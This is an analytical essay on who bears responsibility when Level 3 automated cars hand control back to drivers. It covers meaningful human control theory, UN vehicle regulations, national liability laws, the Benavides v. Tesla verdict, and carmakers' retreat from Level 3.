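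Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about ambulances that would drive themselves without anyone aboard having to touch the wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash, 21 chose the crew on board for ordinary journeys and 19 for emergency ones. Eighteen chose the crew both times and gave them about 85 per cent of the responsibility. The group was small and was considering its own profession, and the questionnaire didn't specify whether the crew could have intervened. Firefighters may feel responsible for whatever their vehicle does, much as drivers in the Delft simulator felt highly responsible for a car that steered itself at a motorcyclist. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for its crashes.

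### Meaningful human control

If people blame whoever is nearest to the wheel, the number of handovers is a poor measure of accountability. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different measure in 2018. Their theory of meaningful human control grew out of a debate about autonomous weapons, where having an operator present had turned out to guarantee very little. Calvert (2025) describes the theory's two conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*.

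A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour follows the relevant human reasons. People don't want to injure cyclists, so a car that tracks this reason slows down on its own when a cyclist wobbles. The Uber car failed the condition when it detected a pedestrian and didn't brake.

The tracing condition requires at least one person, in the design or use of the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that they may have to answer for it. Calvert and colleagues found nobody in the three crashes who clearly did both. The drivers could be expected to know they might face blame, but they couldn't do the monitoring the cars required. The manufacturers knew their systems' limits but used disclaimers to pass the responsibility on. The judgement about the manufacturers is less certain than the rest, because a disclaimer is better evidence of a company's legal strategy than of what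 its engineers feel responsible for.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged reasons on a scale from distant to near to sort out whose reasons a car should follow. Distant reasons are general and explain behaviour over a long period, such as society's wish for safe streets or the woman's wish to get home. Nearer reasons explain particular actions, such as her decision to pass the van after the next oncoming car. Her reason for touching the brake, that a cyclist has just swung out, is nearer still. An engineer or a lawmaker can therefore have some control over a car years after finishing their work, if the car still behaves as their reasons require.

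A car can follow its driver's reasons well while ignoring those of other road users. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving for comments on particular manoeuvres. In all 37 cases where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted. The same was true in 13 of the 54 cases where they felt safe. In some of those 13, drivers felt safe because they were ready to override the car. The study considered only the driver's reasons, so a car that speeds because its driver likes speed would count as a success by its measure, even if it endangered pedestrians.

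Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the theory into four properties that engineers can aim for, and each of them catches a fault in one of the crashes above:

- The designers define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. A car that confidently misjudges cyclists, and never asks for help, is operating outside any domain they could defend.
- The people and the software have compatible pictures of what is going on. The woman and her car don't if the screen leaves out a cyclist.
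- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. Two seconds' notice gives the driver all the responsibility and almost none of the ability.
- Each action of the software links back to people who know that they are responsible. When the car keeps going for twelve seconds after a request, someone should be on record as having chosen that.

### The fourth strategy at a zebra crossing

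Mecacci and his colleagues base their own proposal on this theory. They ask who should control which part of the traffic, and when, rather than whether cars should adapt to people or people to cars. Their example is a zebra crossing with four groups, ranked from lowest to highest: pedestrians and cyclists, the people in the vehicles, the engineers who design the cars, and the road authority together with the public it represents. In their proposal, the cars should follow the reasons of the lowest group whose aims fit with those of every group above it.

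Usually that means the pedestrian. When he crosses lawfully, the cars stop. If a driver wants to keep going, her aim conflicts with the law, so her car does not give her operational control and stops anyway. If the pedestrian stands in the road to annoy people, his aim conflicts with the law, and priority passes to the people in the vehicle. The driver can then sound the horn, take over and steer carefully round him, or leave the car to a preset response. The limits set by the engineers and the law still prevent her from running him over.

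Drivers do much less in this design than in the cooperative one. The car gives them the option to take back control mainly when someone is misusing the crossing, and it can also withhold control. Engineers and regulators do more, because their decisions determine what the car ordinarily does.

The example assumes that a car can distinguish a man who is blocking the road from one who is confused, or looking for his keys. City traffic is hard for automated cars because it requires this kind of judgement about other people. Mecacci and his colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that well-designed streets and physical barriers could help. They also propose educating pedestrians for their share of control, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint that other strategies burden people who never chose to have automated cars around them. Finally, they would allow some speeding, for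 the sake of freedom, where it endangers few people, but if engineers decide where that is, they are again doing the legislators' job.

### Someone who can explain breaking a rule

A good reply to these objections is that traffic sometimes requires people to break rules, and a breach needs a justification. The only way past the van may be across a solid line. A driver who crosses it can defend herself if she had no lawful alternative, broke the rule no more than the situation required, and is willing to explain her reasons to a court that can accept or reject them. An engineer who wrote the software three years earlier and never saw the street can explain a general policy, but not why crossing was right at that moment, with two cyclists in the gap. The software can supply a log of what it detected and calculated, but supplying a log isn't the same as taking responsibility for the choice.

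Mecacci and his colleagues partly agree. They suggest that if a person is meaningfully in control when an automated car has to break the law, courts could treat the case much like a human driver's.

This is probably the best argument for involving a driver, but it supports a narrower design than the one proposed. The driver can give reasons for a manoeuvre only if she had time to form them, so the car has to stop first. She doesn't need to steer, because approving the manoeuvre also makes it her decision, provided she looked. She may not even need to be in the car, if remote staff can see enough of the street to judge the manoeuvre. Many breaches of traffic rules are also predictable. Lawmakers could allow any vehicle to cross a solid line at walking pace to pass an obstruction, and then nobody would have to justify doing so. The driver would be needed only for unusual situations that no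 lawmaker or engineer had thought of.

### When many people share control

One danger of spreading control over drivers, engineers, managers and regulators is that, after a crash, each can truthfully say that they made only a small contribution and relied on the others. The engineer met the specification, the manager had the regulator's approval, the regulator trusted the company's tests, and the driver trusted the car.

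Calvert and other researchers at Delft score a driving system on whether anyone operates it, how far humans are involved, how well they understand the system, and how well they understand their moral responsibility for it. They give each item the highest score that any one person or system reaches, and the final score is the lowest of the four. The final score can therefore be high even if no single one of them does well on all four items. A car that could drive itself or let a person drive scored 5, 4, 2 and 2 out of 5, for a final score of 2.

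But an engineer might score 5 for understanding the system and 1 for accepting responsibility, while the driver scores 1 and 5. The method takes the best score on each item and gives the pair 5 out of 5, although neither could answer for a crash. Taking each person's lower score, and then the higher of those two, would give 1. That is closer to the tracing condition, which requires the same person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. It is also closer to what went wrong in the three crashes.

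Returning control to a driver avoids this confusion by identifying one person, but she can answer for only part of what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, as summarised by Calvert and colleagues, distinguish four kinds of responsibility that automation can weaken. There may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. The people involved may be unable to explain what they and the machine did. Public agencies may give citizens no explanation. Designers and users of the system may not recognise their duties until it is too late. The woman on the narrow street can sometimes fairly be blamed, but she can't explain why the software predicted that the cyclist would wait, or why the city allowed the car into that street.

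Several people therefore have to be answerable, each for a part defined before the crash. One engineer signs for how much notice the car gives and what it does when nobody responds. Another signs for the tests of the display, and an official signs for the decision to let the car use narrow streets. If the car then hits the second cyclist, his family can find out who was responsible for leaving him off the screen, and the driver has to answer only for whether she looked.

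## How the law divides duties between driver and manufacturer

Suppose the woman is reading in a Level 3 car at 30 km/h when it detects a van blocking the street ahead and requests a takeover. She doesn't respond. After ten seconds, the car begins to brake gently, at 2 m/s². Two seconds later, at about 16 km/h, she grabs the wheel, steers around the van and hits a cyclist.

Four kinds of law apply to this crash, and they may differ on who was driving. Technical approval rules determine whether the manufacturer could sell a car that returns control in this way. Traffic law determines whether the woman behind the wheel committed an offence such as careless driving. Criminal law covers whether anyone deserves punishment for injuring the cyclist, and civil law determines who must compensate him.

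### The ten-second rule

The most detailed rules on takeover requests are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a technical standard for Level 3 cars that keep themselves in lane. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty records. A driver may switch the system on only where the road is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic, so the regulation doesn't cover narrow city streets. The car may travel at up to 130 km/h where the system is allowed, but it may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

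Under the regulation, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning its minimal risk manoeuvre. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop at once. People often describe the rule as giving drivers ten seconds' notice, but it doesn't guarantee that the road ahead will stay clear for that long.

After requesting a takeover, the system must keep driving until the driver takes over, and it must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If the car hit a cyclist five seconds after the request, the driver's failure to respond would not excuse the manufacturer under this standard.

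The regulation distinguishes planned events, which are known in advance, from unplanned ones. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must request that the driver take over early enough for it to stop in time if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The van would count as an unplanned event.

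Under one clause, a car waiting for the driver to take over may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because an obstacle is in the way. A van that fills the lane clearly qualifies, but a stream of oncoming cars that the software can't predict might not. The clause makes sense on a motorway, where a stationary car is a hazard. In a city, it is safer to stop first and return control afterwards, which the clause would make harder, so a version for city streets would have to relax it.

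The driver can end the handover by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, or by taking hold of the wheel while the car confirms that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking at the road ahead or into the mirrors. But Victor and colleagues found that drivers can look straight at an obstacle and still hit it, so she could pass this check without understanding what is happening on the street.

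### Germany and Great Britain

Approval rules govern what manufacturers build, but national law determines whether the person in the driver's seat has committed an offence. Germany and Great Britain start from opposite positions on that question. The table applies both countries' rules to the same crash, as if a regulator had approved the car for the street and set the transition period at ten seconds.

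| Moment | The car, on the model of Regulation 157 | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Drives | She is the driver but may look away | She is not liable for how the car drives |
| First ten seconds | Still drives | She must take over without delay | Still not liable, unless she takes control |
| After ten seconds without a response | Brings itself to a stop | She has probably breached her duty | Her immunity has ended |
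| After she takes the wheel | Has switched off | She drives as usual | She drives as usual |

Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered Level 3 cars since 2017. Under section 1a, a person who switches on the automation and uses it is still the driver, even though she isn't steering. Section 1b allows her to turn her attention away from the traffic as long as she stays alert enough to respond. She must take over without delay when the car prompts her to, or when it is obvious that the automation can no longer work as intended.

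The German Act sets no time limit in seconds for taking back control. A court could find that the driver was late after six seconds if she had heard the chime but finished reading her page first, or it could excuse a delay of twelve seconds if the request was hard to perceive. Her duty therefore doesn't begin when the car's ten seconds run out. If her delay or careless steering injured the cyclist, she could be prosecuted for negligent injury under the ordinary criminal code. An engineer could too, in principle, but a prosecutor would have to show whose carelessness caused the crash.

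The cyclist doesn't have to wait for that. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries caused by its operation, whether or not anyone was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The driver is also liable unless she can show she wasn't at fault. The Act doubles the cap on compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million when an automated function caused the damage. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer by proving a defect.

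These provisions do not explicitly exclude city streets, but the car must meet the applicable technical rules and the driver must use the automation as its description intends. For a car approved under Regulation 157, that intended use rules out the narrow street. A separate part of the Act, added in 2021, allows driverless vehicles in approved areas, including cities, under a technical supervisor who may be elsewhere.

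Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" rather than the driver while an authorised car is driving itself. She must still be fit to drive, but she commits no offence through the way the car drives. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the car's driving and can face fines or lose the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give false or incomplete safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

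The car can end the immunity with a "transition demand". The demand must be perceptible and give the user enough time to prepare, and the car must deal safely with a user who fails to respond. When the transition period expires, she can be judged as a driver again, even if the automation is still bringing the car to a stop. In the crash above, she loses her immunity two seconds before she touches the wheel. The transition period gives her a clearer deadline than the German duty to act without delay, but it places a heavy responsibility on whoever sets its length.

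British civil law separates compensating the victim from deciding who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, and can then pursue the manufacturer. If the user had already taken over, the insurer pays under the ordinary motor policy. An injured cyclist can claim from the same insurer either way, so he doesn't have to prove whether the car or the user was driving at the moment of the collision.

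The British scheme could cover city streets, because the regulator authorises each car for particular places and circumstances. The scheme isn't yet in full operation. In December 2025 the government was still gathering evidence for the detailed regulations, which it aimed to complete in the second half of 2027. It had earlier promised to bring forward permits for driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, but those permits don't cover a user-in-charge, who may have to drive.

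### China's first permits

China's industry ministry issued its first two permits for Level 3 cars in December 2025. One allows a Changan car to drive itself in congestion at up to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing, and the other allows an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on expressways in Beijing. Neither permit covers streets shared with cyclists. Companies taking part in the pilot operate the cars, and private buyers can't use the function.

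If an automated car hits a cyclist, China's Road Traffic Safety Law generally requires the motor vehicle's side to pay whatever compulsory insurance doesn't, and reduces the amount if the cyclist was at fault. The legislature wrote those rules for human drivers. A 2022 Shenzhen regulation specifically covers automated cars. It makes the driver liable first, then allows the driver to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. This protects the cyclist, but the driver has to prove what was wrong with the software.

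### Regulation 185

In June 2026, a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum put identical rules into two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. More than half of the 62 parties to the older agreement, which dates from 1958, voted, and all of them voted in favor. Members of that agreement accept cars that another member has approved. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to it.

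Draft UN Regulation 185 isn't law yet. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Until then, the European Union has one set of rules for fully automated vehicles and, according to the text on EUR-Lex, leaves other automated vehicles to Regulation 157. Neither covers a Level 3 car that returns control on city streets.

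Regulation 185 could close that gap, because it doesn't restrict automation to one kind of road. The manufacturer declares an operational design domain and has to show that the car is safe within it. The rules also allow for a "fallback user", who takes over when the system signals a handover. But governments already want to change parts of the regulation, including the handover.

In early October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, submitted a series of amendments (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They say the text doesn't clearly define when a handover begins, and that an advance warning to prepare shouldn't count as the start. The amendments would require the automation to keep safe control until the handover is complete and to reduce its input gradually as the driver takes over. If the driver isn't suitably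 engaged when the time runs out, the car would have to cancel the handover and bring itself to a safe state.

Under that last proposal, the woman's car could not stop steering just because ten seconds had passed. The automation would reduce its input gradually, which is a form of shared control, and could increase it again if she steered dangerously. These proposals are requests for a second phase of work, and the forum hasn't accepted them.

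### Hands on the wheel or eyes on the road

City driving at Level 2 is already legal in Europe. The human is the driver throughout, so the timeline of a crash hardly matters. UN Regulation 171 covers these "driver control assistance systems", and its official text on EUR-Lex treats them as SAE Level 2. If the car steers at a cyclist in a city street without warning, the starting point under traffic law in most countries is the driver's failure to watch.

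Regulators differ in how they check that the driver is watching. BMW's planned city assistant requires the driver's hands on the wheel in German cities. This fits the original version of Regulation 171, which treated a driver who had let go of the wheel as disengaged. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the Dutch vehicle authority approved on 10 April 2026, allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel in the city too.

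The Dutch authority, RDW, says that sensors monitor whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether her hands are available to take the wheel immediately. If she seems inattentive, the car warns her, and if she remains inattentive, it temporarily locks her out of the system. RDW stresses that the car "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible and may not read a newspaper. RDW adds that BMW has approval for hands-off driving with automated lane changes, but only on the motorway.

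The two cars also follow different legal routes. Tesla's approval is provisional and, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, doesn't rest on EU-wide regulations, which don't yet cover the technology. It was valid only in the Netherlands when RDW issued it. Other countries may recognise it, but EU-wide validity requires a majority vote of the member states. RDW told the European Commission in April that it would seek one, as Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) reported. On 23 June, Finland's regulator, Traficom (2026), was still assessing whether the system was safe in Finnish conditions.

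The rules may move towards Tesla's approach. A UN working party has adopted draft amendments to Regulation 171 that would allow more hands-off driving and let the car start more manoeuvres itself. Norway's representative welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but feared that the changes would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objects that Tesla's system seems to go beyond even those amendments.

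RDW claims that strict monitoring makes Tesla's system safer than other assistance systems. It tested the car for more than eighteen months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, written after questions in the Dutch parliament in June, says RDW also used data from recent Teslas without the system. Those cars are a fairer comparison than the average American car, which Tesla uses. RDW also warns that the European and American versions of the system aren't comparable, so neither Tesla's American crash figures nor the American investigation into glare can show whether the Dutch approval was right.

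Neither requirement proves that a driver is ready. A hand on the wheel shows that she can steer soon, and the Delft experiment with the motorcyclist suggests that this helps when the automation makes a mistake. Only a camera shows which way she is facing. A regulator could demand both, and there is a good case for doing so on streets where a cyclist can appear within two seconds. But a driver who hits a cyclist is in much the same legal position under either requirement.

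### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Even when a rule keeps the driver responsible, others can also be liable. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

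Tesla argued that McGee was to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

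The first two sums are Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million in compensation. The jury put twice as much fault on the driver as on Tesla, but Tesla owes nearly double the entire compensation because punitive damages are meant to punish a company's conduct and don't depend on its share of the fault. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said that the evidence "more than supports" it.

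Tesla has appealed, and several organisations filed arguments supporting it in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company deserves no punishment because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company can behave badly enough to deserve punishment even when someone else behaved worse. Florida's attorney general wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it would leave about $128 million in punitive damages.

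The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, raises the objection with most bearing on car design. In its summary of its brief, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the Chamber urges the court not to impose a duty to fit safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If the court agrees, a manufacturer that monitors drivers badly will face less legal risk when its competitors do the same. The Chamber's page listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

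The verdict shows that a jury can divide the blame between driver and manufacturer when the driver has plainly failed. It is one jury's decision under Florida law, about a Level 2 system from 2019, and the appeal could overturn it. The jurors did not have to decide how quickly a driver must respond to a takeover request, which would be the central question in a Level 3 case.

### What the logs must show

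All these rules depend on knowing when the car returned control. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it requests a takeover and why, when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and when it detects a collision. The recorder must also log each time the car weakened or blocked the driver's steering or braking. The data must survive a serious crash, and the manufacturer must protect them from tampering.

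The required timestamps show whole seconds and may be wrong by up to one second. In the crash above, the log might show the request at 14:03:10, the start of the stop at 14:03:20, the woman's steering at 14:03:22 and the collision at 14:03:23. If the last two times are each off by a second in opposite directions, she may have been in control for three seconds, long enough to notice a cyclist and brake, or for almost no time. The errors would usually be smaller if a single clock recorded both times, and investigators can compare the log with the event data recorder, which stores details such as speed and braking just before a crash. But a court that has to decide whether she took over before or after a deadline needs times accurate to tenths of a second.

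The log also leaves out much of what would show whether she had a fair chance. The minimum list doesn't include where she was looking, what the screen displayed or whether the car had detected the cyclist. A car may switch off because the driver has taken the wheel and seems attentive, but the required reasons for switching off don't include this. Even if a log recorded her as attentive, the reliability of that record would depend on the camera software. In the San Antonio crash, a brief glance at the road reset Ford's timer.

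Images would help, and a correction of April 2026 to the global technical regulation that parallels Regulation 185 makes them mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If the collision is the trigger, the images would show the cyclist and the woman's swerve, but not the takeover request 13 seconds before the impact or the first six seconds in which she ignored it. Recordings of a handover should therefore start at the takeover request.

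Even complete pictures may not explain why the car needed help. In a paper for the October meeting, Japan points out that some new systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, which makes it hard to find the cause of a crash. Investigators might then be able to tell from the log who was driving at each moment, but not whether the software had made a mistake that a better design would have avoided.

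The cyclist also has to obtain the data. Regulation 157 leaves access to national law. After a crash, Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the car's keeper to have the stored data passed to anyone who needs them for a claim, and extends the storage period from six months to three years. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must also apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. Courts will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if it refuses, to presume that the car was defective. The directive covers only products that go on the market after that date, so anyone injured by a car already on the road will have to rely on the older rules.

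## What developers object to, and the replies

Several developers have decided not to sell cars that issue takeover requests, and laws on those requests only matter if someone does. The 2023 restatement named no company complaining that innovation is hindered, but engineers and executives have made that complaint under their own names. They have also argued that people can't take over reliably, that the cars are unprofitable, and that a car that still needs a driver defeats the purpose of automation.

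### Google's commuters

Google once intended to sell a car that drove itself on motorways and returned control to the driver in tricky situations. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said that Google had considered motorway automation a quick way to get on the market (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*).

Waymo's own account, *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), describes the trial that changed the company's mind. In autumn 2012, Google lent automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for their commutes. Each volunteer drove onto the motorway, settled into a lane and switched on the automation. They signed forms promising to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew a camera was filming them. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said 140 employees tested the technology,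 according to Fortune (2016).

The volunteers liked the cars and soon stopped watching the road. At 65 mph, one turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. In 2017, Waymo showed reporters videos of people napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones. Two former Google engineers remembered worse behaviour, including employees climbing into the back seat or out of an open window, according to Arkansas Online (2017). A Waymo spokesman disputed their account but confirmed the laptop incident and other "egregious" acts.

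Krafcik said the company gave up on handovers a couple of days after the nap. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," he said. He joined in 2015, after Google made the decision, and the dates don't quite agree, since Waymo's spokeswoman said the filmed tests took place in 2013. In all the accounts, though, people stopped paying attention within weeks. In a speech quoted in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Krafcik also said that the better a company makes driver assistance, the more likely people are to trust it too much.

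The trial is good evidence against asking commuters to supervise a car, which is what Level 2 requires. It is weaker evidence against Level 3, because nobody had told these drivers that they could look away and wait for an alert. Level 3 drivers also lose track of the traffic, so Krafcik's explanation still applies, but it matters less if the car stops before it returns control. The trial also divided the driving in advance, much as the proposal does, with the volunteers driving the local streets and the merge themselves. None of these accounts mentions a problem with that part, though Google published no crash figures or comparison that would show it was safe.

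Some engineers think no design can fix handovers. John Leonard, a mechanical engineer at MIT, said in 2017 that Level 3 was "unsolvable" and that the idea of a human as a reliable backup was "a fallacy". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, has a more specific objection. In a February 2026 Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE, he points out that a Level 3 car must detect that it needs a human, warn the driver, and keep driving until the driver takes over, for at least six seconds and probably much longer. He would prefer a Level 4 car that works in enough conditions to be useful.

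Smith's argument is persuasive for motorways, where a car that can drive safely for that long in a situation it can't handle can almost do without a driver. In the narrow street, a Level 4 car can stop safely behind the delivery van, but it still has to get past. It may need help, which someone already on board could give.

### Does relying on drivers slow progress?

Urmson came close to making the innovation complaint in an interview published by the Rockefeller Foundation, where he said that "you make so much more progress when you're thinking about changing the world" than when making a minor improvement. This is mainly a claim about motivation. He may be right that engineers work harder on a car without a steering wheel than on a better takeover request, but he offered no evidence that intermediate products delay the final one.

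He Xiaopeng, who runs the Chinese carmaker XPeng, makes a more practical objection. He wants China to keep Levels 2 and 4 and skip Level 3, which he says "poses challenges for hardware, software and regulation", according to ChinaEV Home's *Xpeng Unveils Second-Gen VLA, Claims Fivefold Edge in Race to L4 Autonomy* (2026). Developers would have to build and certify an extra kind of car and then replace it. Internet Info Agency (2026) lists Tesla and Baidu among the other companies that favour going straight to Level 4.

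He objects to letting drivers look away and then calling them back, not to relying on them at all. The Level 2 cars he would keep rely on drivers even more than Level 3 cars do. He also argues that Level 3 is close to Level 2 because the driver remains responsible, but that isn't true everywhere. Britain, for example, gives a user-in-charge immunity.

Huawei, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, takes the opposite view. Jin Yuzhi, who heads that business, says a Level 4 car has to be ten times safer than a human driver. He thinks developers can achieve this only by collecting real-world data and letting users adapt through Level 3, according to another report by Internet Info Agency (2026). He adds that Level 3 begins to move liability from owners to manufacturers. An official of SAE-China, China's society of automotive engineers, also called Level 3 the necessary route to mass sales,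 according to Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026).

Huawei's own schedule doesn't quite fit Jin's argument. AutoTechInsight's *Huawei outlines Level 3-to-Level 4 autonomy rollout with 2026 low-speed pilots* reports that the company planned to begin low-speed Level 4 pilots in cities in 2026 and to sell Level 3 on a large scale in 2027. If the pilots can start before those sales, developing Level 4 cars doesn't depend on Level 3, though selling them in large numbers might.

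Other carmakers expect to learn from supervised cars. Ford says that customers have driven more than a billion miles with BlueCruise and that it uses the data to train and test the next generation (Broadband Breakfast, *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes a wider shift towards advanced Level 2 systems, which collect data while bringing in revenue and preparing regulators for more automation.

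The value of such data depends on where the cars drive. BlueCruise is a motorway system, and a billion miles of motorway driving include very few cyclists edging past delivery vans. A supervised car in the city would record many more of these situations, and whenever the driver took over, the recording would show how a person handled them.

Returning control could slow learning in one way, though, because the software eventually has to try negotiating with other drivers to learn how. If the driver always takes over at the van, engineers can't observe whether the software's own plan would have worked. They can have it calculate a plan in the background and compare that with what she did. But the oncoming driver reacted to her movements, not to the ones the software planned, so the comparison can't show whether he would have waited for the automation.

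Waymo launched a driverless service without first selling a Level 3 car, so Level 3 isn't a necessary step, at least for taxis. That doesn't show that selling one would have slowed Waymo down. Waymo also used human supervisors, but they were trained staff, so the disagreement is mostly about whether customers should do this job.

### What Level 3 costs and earns

The commercial objection has the most evidence. According to the Reuters report, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed people in the industry and estimated that developing a Level 3 system for motorways costs up to $1.5 billion, roughly twice as much as a Level 2 system that works even on city streets. "We don't know if Level 3 ever makes financial sense," said Paul Thomas, who runs the North American business of the parts supplier Bosch. Krafcik said that carmakers and customers who had tried Level 3 were finding that "the juice isn't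 worth the squeeze". His view isn't surprising, since he sits on the board of the carmaker Rivian and used to run a company that had bet against handovers, but what has happened to Level 3 products supports it.

Mercedes-Benz began offering Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, and later became the only carmaker to sell a Level 3 system in the United States. According to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, the German version was at first limited to 60 km/h in dense traffic, and the limit later rose to 95 km/h. The American version worked only on approved motorways, in daylight and suitable weather, at up to 40 mph. The system let the driver read in a traffic jam in good weather, and S&P Global, a market-analysis company, puts the price of such a system at €6,000 to €7,000.

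If a carmaker spends $1.5 billion on development and keeps a hypothetical $3,000 from each sale after paying for the extra sensors and computers, it has to sell about 500,000 systems to recover its development costs. It is unlikely to sell that many as an expensive option on a few luxury models.

The carmakers that tried Level 3 have pulled back. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in 2026, and Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its system in 2025 because of the cost, the technical difficulty and doubts about demand. BMW is dropping Level 3 from the updated 7 Series. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand wasn't high enough to make it profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business emerged. BMW had previously withdrawn a promise to offer Level 3 on its iX electric car, but the reason it gave then was safety,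 according to Fortune (2021).

Level 3 is not necessarily finished. In June 2026, Georges Massing, who leads Mercedes' work on driver assistance, said "we are not giving up on Level 3" in an interview with Dickmann (2026), and described a new version for speeds up to 130 km/h and more kinds of weather. In November, the company's chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, admitted that it had been "too early", and Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, reports a plan to skip to Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz compared these statements and concludes that Mercedes has changed its priorities rather than abandoned Level 3. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better development tools to make the next Level 3 systems more viable, but forecasts that advanced Level 2 will grow much faster until 2030.

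These failures involved one kind of Level 3, a costly system that worked on few roads and mostly at low speed. Customers turned it down, but they might judge a faster or cheaper one differently. The price comparison also gives no reason to remove the human. Much of the saving at Level 2 comes from using the customer as an unpaid safety monitor. A Level 3 manufacturer has to pay for equipment that keeps the car safe while the driver reads, and accept more legal risk meanwhile. Commercial pressure is therefore pushing carmakers towards the arrangement that worked so badly in Google's trial, although they now have cameras that warn inattentive drivers.

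### Freeing people from driving

Waymo said in 2017 that it wanted to let "passengers stay passengers", which is also an objection to any design that keeps a driver. Krafcik described the aim as a car that requires no driver monitoring or driving licence. In its 2015 account, Google said it had also been persuaded by the chance to help everyone get around, "not just people who can drive".

There is no good reply to the objection that these cars exclude people who can't drive. A car that returns control in a narrow street is useless to a blind woman travelling alone, even if it rarely does so. A design that requires only a decision from the passenger might suit someone who can see the street but can't steer, but not in a country where supervising the car requires a driving licence.

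People who can drive may still gain a lot from partial automation. Doug Field, who leads Ford's work on electric cars and software, told Reuters that "we can start saving them time immediately". The volunteers in Google's trial found their commutes less stressful and tiring, and one woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. But they were supposed to watch the road the whole time, and a stricter system would remove any relief that came from not watching it.

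How much time a driver gets back depends on the route. A commute with 15 kilometres of motorway at 100 km/h and 5 kilometres of city at 20 km/h takes 24 minutes, 9 on the motorway and 15 in the city. A motorway Level 3 system frees the 9 minutes, but one limited to 60 km/h frees none unless there is a jam. The 2023 proposal could also free much of the city driving, but in short spells between calls to take over, long enough to answer a message but not to work or rest properly. Massing seems to share this view of what customers want, since he told Dickmann that automation "becomes truly interesting at Level 4", where "you can sleep".

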